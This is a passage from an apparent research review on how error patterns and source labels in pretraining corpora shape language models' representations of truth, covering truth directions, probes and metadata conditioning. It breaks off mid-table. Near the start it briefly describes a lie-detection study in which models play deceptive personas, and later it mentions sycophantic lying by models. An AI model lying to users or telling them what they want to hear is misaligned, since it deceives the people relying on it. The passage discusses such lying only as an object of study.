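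The same explanation could apply when a user asks a model to play a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) asks whether adopting a persona changes only the model's output or also its internal representation of what is true. It gives the example of a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, which denies all knowledge of DNA. If large models store several answers and pick one, as the arithmetic network seems to, a probe should still be able to recover the modern answer while the model is playing Darwin.

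*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also describes a later version of the persona idea, the Persona Selection Model. On this view, a model always selects the persona that best fits its context, because pretraining led it to take on the role of whoever wrote the text. An assistant's ordinary answers would then depend on a persona just as much as its imitation of Darwin does.

Researchers can't tell whether a probe detects knowledge or sincerity unless some false answers come from speakers who are not trying to deceive anyone. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of how to detect deception in models, includes such speakers. It has models play 36 roles and answer the same 30 questions in each. Some roles are deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and some are honest, such as a fact checker. Others are sincerely ignorant or deny what they know, so false or missing answers don't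 all have the same motive. However, a prompt assigns each role, whereas a model reading an ordinary corpus has to infer a writer's sincerity from the text.

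## How the pattern of errors in a corpus shapes what a model learns about truth

Two corpora with the same number of false statements can teach a model different things, depending on whether the errors are concentrated on a few unreliable pages or spread across all pages, and whether they are unrelated or all follow from one mistaken belief. Two controlled studies have varied these patterns. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that cluster in the same text. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, studied errors that agree with one another.

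### Why false statements might appear together

In many language models, true and false statements separate along a direction in the activations, called a truth direction. A probe that reads this direction can sometimes distinguish true statements from false ones on subjects as different as sums and capital cities. Ravfogel and colleagues asked why next-token prediction would produce such a direction, since nothing in pretraining labels a statement as true.

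Ravfogel and colleagues start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which says that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. The persona hypothesis predicts the same pattern, but in their reading it relies on differences in vocabulary or style between truthful and untruthful writers. Co-occurrence would help a model even if every page were written in the same style, because whether one claim is true would still be evidence about whether the next one is.

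To check the hypothesis on real text, they used a dataset in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned in an article happened. Of 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because an event can get the negative label even when the sentence describing it is accurate. The label means that the article reports that something did not happen, as in a sentence about a driver who was unable to stop in time. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the dataset in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event from the article alone and to ignore outside knowledge.

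Reported non-events can also cluster because of an article's subject. An article about a cancelled festival will mention several things that never took place. One annotation rule may have added to the clustering, since it extended the label from an event that did not happen to the events it depended on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled the underlying collection in *MAVEN*, took the articles from English Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news. The hypothesis is still plausible, but testing it would require fact-checked documents.

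### What it is worth to know whether a text is true

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial corpus in which the hypothesis holds exactly. Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are the attributes stated for them. A true example might read "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x).

A hidden variable T determines whether an example is true. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and the generator draws both attributes at random from the A attributes in the vocabulary. The subjects are unrelated, so y helps predict y′ only by indicating whether the example is true.

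Suppose that a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores T. Its best prediction for y′ gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A, and each wrong one a probability of (1 − ρ)/A. When A is large, the average loss is close to

H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A, where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The term (1 − ρ) log A is the loss from guessing a random attribute in the false examples, which no model can avoid. The binary entropy, H₂(ρ), is the loss from uncertainty about whether an example is true or false. A model that has inferred T from the first pair has zero loss on true examples and a loss of log A on false ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log A. Inferring T therefore lowers the average loss by H₂(ρ).

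The saving is 1 bit per example at ρ = 0.5, 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. It is greatest when true and false examples are equally common, because the model can then learn the most from the first pair.

Even at ρ = 0.99, using T greatly reduces the loss on an individual false example. With 512 attributes, a model that does not use T has a loss of about 15.6 bits on a random y′, because it has put almost all its probability on the correct attribute. A model that detects that the first pair is false has a loss of 9 bits, because it spreads its probability evenly over the 512 attributes. The average reduction in loss is small only because false examples are rare.

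### How a small network detects a false pair

To see how a network might compute T, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. This network represents each token as a vector. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, here weighting all tokens equally. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length, and the network turns it into a score for each possible next token.

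After training, each subject adds its stored attribute to the total and subtracts itself, and each attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. The table shows the contributions for a true pair and a false pair, each contribution having size 1.

| Source | France, Paris | France, Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | + Paris − France | + Paris − France |
| Attribute | + France − Paris | + Italy − Rome |
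| Total | 0 | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |
| Length of total | 0 | 2 |

What the network has stored about France matches the text in the true pair, so the contributions cancel and the vector is shorter than for the false pair, where they do not cancel. In general, if the subject subtracts itself with weight α₁ and adds its attribute with weight β₁, and the attribute adds its subject with weight α₂ and subtracts itself with weight β₂, the squared length is greater for a false pair than for a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

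The network then reads the second subject, Churchill's nationality, and adds its stored attribute, "British". After a true first pair, the vector contains little else, so "British" makes up a large part of it after normalisation. After a false first pair, the leftover terms take up part of the vector's fixed length, so "British" gets a lower score. "Paris" is also left over from the first pair and gets the same score as "British". With the position weights set to 0 and every other weight set to 1, the score for "British" is about 0.27 after "Paris" and 0.24 after "Rome".

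Ravfogel and colleagues proved two results about a network with this structure. First, the correct attribute scores higher than every alternative after a true pair, but only ties for the highest score after a false pair. In effect, the network is more confident in its memory when the preceding text agrees with that memory.

The second result is that the truth direction depends on normalisation. Without it, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones at the first attribute. Take the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome and the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Before normalisation, each vector is the sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute, so the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false ones. A linear probe would therefore give both sets the same total score, so it cannot score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below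 it.

Normalisation removes this obstacle. One entry in each vector records the token's position, and before normalisation it is always 1. Dividing the vector by its length makes this entry smaller for false pairs, whose vectors are longer. A probe that reads only this entry can then separate true pairs from false ones.

### Facts first, truth later

A third theorem shows that, in a simplified version of the network, two large training steps on predicting the first attribute, followed by one on predicting the second, are enough to create this structure, apart from small errors. The first step stores the facts. Most of the remaining structure depends on normalisation, which changes the direction in which training adjusts the weights.

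Ravfogel and colleagues then removed many of the simplifications and trained the whole network, including the token vectors and the attention. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Learning took place in two phases:

- Within the first 1,000 batches of training data, the network memorised the facts. It predicted the correct second attribute with a probability near 1, even after a false first pair.
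- After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false first pair.

The order makes sense because a network must memorize a fact before it can detect that a statement contradicts it. Raising ρ delayed the second phase, but the separation still appeared at ρ = 0.999, where tracking T saves only about 0.01 bits per example.

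They repeated the experiment with short English statements from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as who speaks which language. They paired true statements with true ones and false with false, and trained ordinary small transformers with two to nine layers. The two phases appeared again. Each network saw only one kind of fact at a time, so this experiment does not explain how a single direction could come to cover many subjects.

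### A corpus with no falsehoods

The simplified network learned to separate true from false even when the corpus contained no false examples, because it can learn from true examples alone to cancel each subject against its correct attribute. When a false pair appears for the first time, the cancellation fails and the vector is longer. In the theorem, the false examples contribute almost nothing to the structure, because their random attributes average out.

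This result depends on fixed attention, which forces the network to attend to the first pair whether or not it is useful. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the network learn its attention at ρ = 1, the separation did not appear. Every first pair in such a corpus is true, so the first pair never helps predict y′. Their calculation shows that training moves attention away from the first pair and onto the second subject, which determines the answer. The network then has no information with which to detect a false first pair in later text. They acknowledge that the calculation does not explain why the separation survives trained attention when ρ is slightly below 1.

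The fully trained network could learn the facts from correct text alone, but it needed at least a few false examples to learn to use the truth of one statement in predicting the next. This result is relevant to whether developers should remove all unreliable text, but it does not settle the question because the corpus contained only one kind of statement.

### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

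Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Meta's Llama-3-8B. They gave it a series of statements about which language a person speaks and measured the probability of the correct last word in the final statement. That probability was 4.55 times lower when the two preceding statements were false than when they were true.

They then averaged the eleventh-layer activations for true and for false statements and added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so the direction affects what the model writes. The experiment covered only one kind of fact and does not show how Llama acquired the direction.

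Ravfogel and colleagues tested copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved at many points in its pretraining. They gave each copy short runs of statements that were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the final fact correctly, how well a probe could tell a true context from a false one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context.

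| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

In Pythia, the phases overlap. The probe improved while the model was still learning the facts, perhaps because a real corpus keeps introducing new ones. But the extra uncertainty kept growing after memorisation had nearly levelled off, which is consistent with the results from the small network.

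In Pythia, the truth signal built up gradually across many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation played its proposed role of creating the separation. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could form and expect large models to use others as well.

### "True" here means "frequent"

Statements in the artificial corpus don't describe anything outside it, so the "correct" attribute of a subject is the one the corpus gives most often. If most examples gave Rome as the capital of France, the network would store Rome and treat "Paris" as the contradiction. A probe on such a network would detect disagreement with the majority of the corpus. Such disagreement usually coincides with falsehood for common facts, but it may not for the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

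*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions in large models are less general than early studies suggested. The directions emerged in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Merely instructing a model to evaluate correctness also changed the directions and how well probes generalised. A single vector that measures disagreement with stored facts would not obviously behave this way, since a reasoning task may have no stored answer to compare against.

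*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred well between most of the kinds of truth it tested, including empirical, logical and ethical truth. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training a probe on all the kinds together restored strong performance, so some directions in the model's representations do seem to be general. Post-training moved sycophantic lying further from the other kinds, so the pretraining corpus alone does not determine how the model ends up representing them.

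Probes may also depend on artificial test sentences. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more realistic test sets for two open models. They confirmed part of the earlier findings, but probes still had difficulty with statements the models generated themselves, which a developer would most want to check.

The false attributes in Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus are also random. One example might give Rome as the capital of France, and the next might give Lima. False claims in real text are often more consistent, because people copy them from one another or derive them from a shared theory.

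### Random errors against one consistent rule

Krestnikov tested the effect of this order directly. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency gave no reason to favour the correct solution.

In one version, the wrong solution contained a random but plausible error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type followed the same incorrect rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. A model could learn that rule as easily as the correct one.

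Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on each version. The main measure is the probability a model gives to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gives to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%.

The largest of these transformers, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one rule. The correct solution thus had a modest advantage beyond what its frequency would explain, but only when the errors were random. Krestnikov attributes scores below 50% for consistent errors to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter on average.

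The smaller models' results are harder to interpret. On the corpus with random errors, the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, scored only 18.6%. A model that cannot do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, so this score does not mean it preferred mistakes. In a related test with no errors in the training data, where the score should have been 100%, a model of this size reached 64.1% and the largest reached 99.7%. On another corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, the advantage was present from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

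### Why comparing answers in pairs exaggerates the preference

A more common test compares the probabilities the model assigns to a correct solution and a wrong one. On the same corpus with random errors, the largest model assigned the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs. Most of the difference between this figure and 59.0% comes from the way the test works.

Suppose a problem has four equally likely wrong answers and a model has no preference for truth. The model gives half its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half among the errors, 12.5% each. It therefore scores 100% when the correct answer is compared with one error at a time, even though it gives truth and error the same total probability. It would still score 100% if it gave the correct answer 30% and each error 17.5%, although 70% of its probability would then be on falsehoods.

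If all the errors follow one rule, there is only one wrong answer. The same indifferent model gives it a probability of 50%, so the two answers in the pair are equally likely. A researcher who compared the two results would conclude that the model rejects random errors and accepts consistent ones, but the results differ only in how many wrong answers share that 50%.

This division of probability has a practical benefit because users normally see one answer. If a system always outputs its most probable answer, the indifferent model with four scattered errors will be right every time. Krestnikov's largest models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors, but 35.5% after training with consistent ones. This difference in behaviour does not show that the models trained with random errors had a stronger preference for truth.

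### When varied errors are predictable

Random errors are more varied and less predictable than consistent ones. To separate these properties, Krestnikov devised multiplication errors that were varied but followed a pattern. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten offsets, and a digit of the problem determined which one. In an invented example, the offset for a factor ending in 4 is 6, so the corpus gives 7 × 14 as 104 instead of 98. A model that learns which offset goes with each digit can predict the wrong answers.

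Other versions used the sum of two or three digits to choose the offset, which was harder to learn. In another, the choice depended on all the digits through a formula that no model learned, so the errors were effectively random. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability in larger models, measured against all possible wrong answers. A model with no preference would again score about 50%.

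| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one fixed rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| By three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| By a formula the models did not learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |

The correct answer kept an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. When a single digit determined the error, the correct answer's share fell below half, even though the errors still varied.

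A share below half does not show that the models had come to favour the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got 65.1% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer that the corpus would have used. The probability outside this pair was on other wrong answers. The models may have become less confident in the multiplication itself, and Krestnikov could not distinguish this from a shift towards the false system using the data saved from the runs. The compared corpora also contained different problems.

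### Wikipedia text and an exception

Krestnikov also altered names, places and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs. In one corpus the substitutions were consistent, so the same false name always replaced the same true one. Models of all four sizes trained on this corpus chose the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one false version, so the pairwise test is fair, and it shows that in ordinary prose, too, the models did not favor true text over consistent falsehoods.

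When the substitutions were random, models chose the original about 70% of the time, but this is little evidence that they preferred the truth. A typical paragraph had eight altered details and an enormous number of possible false versions. By the reasoning in the example with four errors, a model with no preference between true and false text would still choose the original in nearly every comparison. Krestnikov tried to apply the better measure to paragraphs with a single altered detail, but each had nearly 2,800 possible substitutes, and even a model trained on unaltered text put only 5.6% of the probability on the true detail. There is therefore no clean result for random errors in natural text.

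One result goes against the general pattern. In a separate series of experiments, where the false answers followed a single rule that stored just one constant, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct answer, and smaller models assigned it more. This false rule was as consistent as the others, so consistency alone may not be enough to neutralise the advantage of a correct answer. Krestnikov does not know which property of the rule made the difference.

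### The compression claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the preprint had a more ambitious explanation, the Compression–Consistency Principle, which holds that models favour truth only to the extent that falsehood is harder to compress. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because probable text needs fewer bits to store. A correct rule takes little space and covers many problems, whereas random mistakes have to be stored separately. A consistent false rule is about as compact as the correct one.

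The principle predicted that the preference for truth would grow steadily as the false system became more complicated. The original evidence seemed to confirm this, since pairwise accuracy rose from 46.6% to 88.3% as the number of false rules rose from one to ten. But adding rules also added possible wrong answers, which inflates pairwise accuracy. When Krestnikov instead measured the correct answer's full share of the probability, it fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In another experiment, the number of constants that a false rule had to store increased from 1 to 64, but the correct answer's share did not rise at 86 million parameters.

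Krestnikov withdrew the claims that there is a steady relationship, that models actively favour consistent errors over correct answers, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size. The apparent preference for consistent errors turned out to reflect the length of the answers. Compression remains a possible interpretation of the contrast between random and consistent errors, but the experiments did not measure it.

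Even the remaining contrast may depend partly on the network's design. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer only 51.2% against random errors, while a model of almost the same size with the newer Qwen3 design gave it 56.8%.

### Random mistakes and organised falsehood

Scattered errors seem to do limited damage when the corpus also states the correct answer often enough. In one of Krestnikov's tests, each problem appeared with four solutions containing random errors for every correct one. The model still gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the solutions. Removing every error from text on a well-covered subject may therefore not be worth a curator's time. It would matter more for an obscure fact that appears only once in the corpus, because if that statement is wrong, the model has no other evidence to learn from.

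Consistent errors are more dangerous than scattered ones because they all repeat the same false version. Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These comparisons are fair because each problem had only one false answer. A filter that looks for disagreement between documents would also miss a set of documents that all repeat the same error.

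Sources can agree on a falsehood without a propaganda campaign. Medical textbooks in 1970 agreed about the cause of ulcers because their authors had learned the same mistaken theory. A curator can correct them only with a reference that does not share the error.

Clustering could help a model keep organised falsehood separate from truth without rejecting it. Suppose that the false examples in Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus used a fixed false attribute for each subject instead of a random one. Their derivation extends to this case, though they did not test it. A model that ignored T would incur an extra loss of H₂(ρ) because it would not know which set of attributes an example used. Tracking T would remove that loss, the same saving as before, but the model would behave differently. After one false statement, a model that has memorised both sets should give the matching falsehood with full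 confidence, whereas the original network would only become less sure of the truth.

A model trained on such a corpus could answer correctly after accurate text and falsely after false text. Without preceding text, it would have to use whichever set was more common. At ρ = 0.5, nothing in the corpus would mark either set as the true one.

Facts about real subjects are connected in ways that these artificial facts are not, and those connections may expose a false theory. When Krestnikov added steps that checked one calculation against another, accuracy on pairs with a consistent false rule rose from 47.2% to 70.9% for the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% for the largest. Krestnikov did not measure the full share of the probability in this experiment, so some of the gain may come from the pairwise test. If the gain is real, a corpus that records how predictions turned out, such as whether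 patients recovered after treatment for stress, could weaken a consistent error more than additional statements that the error is wrong.

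## Telling the model where each document comes from

A source label is a short piece of text attached to a document, such as the web domain it came from. A developer who uses labels doesn't have to identify unreliable documents or remove anything from the corpus, and the model can learn from the documents what each source is like. Deleting unreliable documents would keep organised falsehood out of the corpus, but the developer would have to identify them first and would lose everything else they contain.

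With source labels, a model might learn to write as each source writes, so that a user who puts an encyclopaedia's web address before a question gets an encyclopaedic answer. It could also learn more from some sources than from others, so that facts from good sources shape its answers even without a label. The second effect would be more valuable, because people rarely put a web address before their questions, but it is harder to demonstrate.

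*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the first idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put codes for source and style in front of its training documents. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) used a prefix to identify the subject of each sentence. They put the title of each Wikipedia article in front of its sentences, because "He was born in Ulm" states no usable fact without the title. This prefix shows who a sentence is about, but not whether the sentence is reliable.

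### One alias and two tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model can learn more from one source than from another. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked the aliases to the names. Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand. We will call them "zorvik" and "plamet".

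In the first stage, definitions tagged "zorvik" are always right. One reads "zorvik xyz Cleopatra", and the questions and answers about xyz fit Cleopatra, for example by giving her occupation as queen. Definitions tagged "plamet" are always wrong. One reads "plamet abc Socrates", but the answers about abc describe somebody else, who lived in the United Kingdom. Remembering a definition therefore helps the model predict the answers only if the definition is tagged "zorvik".

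The second stage introduces new aliases and contains only definitions. Suppose the alias bgn stands for Darwin. The model reads either "zorvik bgn Darwin" or "plamet bgn Darwin", with no questions about bgn to show whether the definition is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked what bgn did, and their models answered such questions correctly more often when the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed the training algorithm to do so.

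The models predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well during training, so the tags made little difference to how well the models memorised the definitions. The tags did affect how much the models relied on the definitions to answer questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant" across 20 repetitions with new aliases and tags. Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and, unsurprisingly, increased with size, since the definition of xyz can help only a model that has already learned who Cleopatra was. The effect also appeared in Llama-2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about films, books and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it, and results for T5-3B, a model with a different design, were unclear.

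### What the model learned about the tags

Asking directly for the name behind an alias produced a wider gap between the tags. But the model did better on this question for definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than for those with the reliable tag. The first stage seems to have made the model learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, and especially little from those with the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did best on definitions with the reliable tag.

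Another possibility is that the model learned "zorvik" as "is" and "plamet" as "is not". In that case, "plamet bgn Darwin" would mean that bgn is not Darwin, and the model would be right to ignore it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by using the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The "is" definitions did better on questions that asked for the name, but not on questions about the person's life. Negation alone therefore does not seem to explain the main result.

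They also varied how reliable the tags were. Tags that were right half the time had no effect. When tags were right 95% of the time, wrong definitions from the mostly reliable source influenced the model more than correct definitions from the mostly unreliable one. This resembles trust in a source and has the same drawback, since a good source's occasional errors get too much weight.

A model can favour one source without storing which source a fact came from. When the definitions had the order used above, a probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced an alias. The tag therefore probably has its effect during training rather than when the model answers a question. Measurements of the training updates support this. After the first stage, training on a "zorvik" definition would move the parameters in a direction closer to the one needed for the correct answers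 than training on a "plamet" definition would. It is unclear why the first stage has this effect.

When the name came before the alias, the effect disappeared on the direct questions. This matches a known weakness of language models, which often learn "A is B" but cannot recall that B is A.

In these experiments, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could support one another and lead a model to favour the wrong sources. Labelling a source does not solve this problem if the only evidence about that source comes from a corpus full of the same falsehoods.

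### A marker for facts worth storing

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a source label helps a model store useful facts when most of its training text is junk. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then calculated how many bits of knowledge a model had stored per parameter, based on how accurately it recalled these details. When each person appeared 100 times in training and the corpus contained no junk, a model stored about one bit per parameter.

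They then made seven eighths of the training text junk, without reducing how often each useful person appeared. The junk was biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million. In a run with 200,000 useful people, the average junk person appeared only 0.2 times, so the network could learn almost nothing about them. The useful knowledge stored per parameter fell by a factor of up to 20. Even when each useful person appeared 300 times, the network stored only a third as much as it had with 100 appearances and no junk.

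Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. With 300 exposures, the loss disappeared. A likely reason is that, without the token, the network has no signal for whether a new name will recur, so it uses capacity on people who never appear again.

The junk biographies were as accurate within their invented world as the useful ones, and differed only in how rarely they appeared. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced them with biographies of 1,000 people, repeated many times, the harm disappeared. The token therefore marked text that would recur. Claims on conspiracy sites also recur, so a network that treated such a site the same way would learn its claims more efficiently.

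Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adding domain names to every web page would let a model learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. Their corpus had only two sources, one useful and one useless, so they were much easier to tell apart than sites on the web would be. The size of the benefit may also differ on other corpora. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that learning from a knowledge-rich source mixed with web text can change abruptly instead of improving smoothly.

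### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web pages. Their method, MeCo, puts a page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining. The model reads the domain but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of pretraining uses the text alone, so that the model also works without domains.

A MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens also averaged 56.7%, so training with the addresses achieved the same average with a third less text.

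The score on TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks, rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens achieved most of this gain without labels, scoring 37.8%. The improvement was also not consistent across model sizes. The table gives TruthfulQA scores for models trained with and without addresses.

| Parameters | Training corpus | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
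| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |

At 1.6 billion parameters, addresses helped on all three corpora, most on C4, which gave the lowest average scores. On DCLM, they lowered the score at the other three sizes, though only slightly at 8 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run. To estimate random variation, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run with different text, and the TruthfulQA scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Scores would probably vary more between runs that differed from start to finish.

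A model can also score higher on TruthfulQA while getting worse overall. When Gao and colleagues left out the final stage of training on plain text, the TruthfulQA score rose to 41.0%, but the average over the ten benchmarks fell to 50.3%. The result for the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM is therefore weak evidence that addresses make a model more truthful.

### Putting a trivia site's address before the question

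Users can also put a web address in front of a question to a trained MeCo model. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address. It scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

The trivia site's address accounts for nearly all of the 7.3-point difference between the two sites, since 4chan's address lowered the score by only 1.1 points. Trivia sites publish short questions with short answers, which is also the format of the benchmark, so the address may have raised the score by prompting the model to produce that kind of text. The difference therefore may not show that the model has learned which site is reliable.

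A made-up address can also work. For TruthfulQA, Gao and colleagues invented www.factcheckfun.com, which raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5% to 40.1% and the ordinary model's from 35.2% to 37.1%. The ordinary model improved even though it had not been trained on documents with addresses in front of them. On this benchmark, then, labelled training did not make the model respond more strongly to an address that suggested accuracy. It did help in other ways. For instance, Wikipedia's address reduced the toxicity of both models' output, and reduced it more for the MeCo model.

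### Why meaningless addresses work

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string, the same one for every page from a site. The model again averaged 56.7%. The string shows which pages come from the same site, but not what kind of site it is. After training on many pages with the same string, a model can predict that the next one will have a similar subject, style and vocabulary. The real name adds little because the model can learn what Wikipedia is like from the pages themselves.

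Labels that described each page's topic, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well, averaging 56.6%. A page's topic indicates very little about its accuracy, so grouping similar pages is enough to explain MeCo's benefit.

The model could still be learning about reliability. The tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used were random strings too, and their models learned from the questions and answers which tag to favour. According to Gao and colleagues, a MeCo model may give priority to useful sources, or it may organise the corpus better without learning how good any source is.

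Labels that state a document's quality should help separate these explanations. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared full web addresses with scores for how educational a page is and with labels giving its topic and format. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. With addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training, while the other labels brought no clear benefit.

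They could not reproduce MeCo's advantage. Their version averaged 46.7%, the same as ordinary training, while mixing plain and labelled pages throughout training averaged 47.8%. They suggest that differences in the corpus, model or evaluation method could be responsible.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then made the other labels more detailed. They gave the quality score in tenths of a point instead of whole points, and let a language model describe each page's topic and format freely rather than choose from 576 combinations. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, none of which was TruthfulQA. Results that beat ordinary training are averages of three runs.

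| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality in whole points | 46.6 |
| Quality in tenths of a point | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 |
| Five empty tokens | 47.1 |

The advantage of finer quality labels may come from helping a model sort documents into small groups. If the model used the labels to decide which documents to learn from, a few levels should be enough, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed only two tags. But the corpus had already excluded low-scoring pages, leaving only three whole-point levels, so the coarse label could capture little variation in quality. The score also measures how educational a page is, not whether its claims are correct.

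Even five empty tokens, which carried no information about the document, produced part of the gain. The model used these tokens differently depending on the document's quality, so it could evidently detect something about quality from the text alone. Combining web addresses with detailed quality scores sped up early training, but final performance was about the same as with no labels.

None of these pretraining studies compared sources that differed only in accuracy. Such a test would need two sets of sites with the same topics and similar writing, but with frequent false claims in one set. It would check whether a model trained with random labels absorbs new facts more strongly from the accurate sites, and whether this shows when it answers questions without a label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran this kind of test with artificial definitions, and they name real training data as the next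 step.

### Questions that arrive without a label

Labels may also make a model worse at recognising a source from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). Each document followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training documents began with labels for some or all of these choices, and the rest had none.

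They then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled documents and checked whether the completed documents were grammatical. The table shows the percentage of grammatical documents by the number of tokens the model had seen.

| Choices labelled in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
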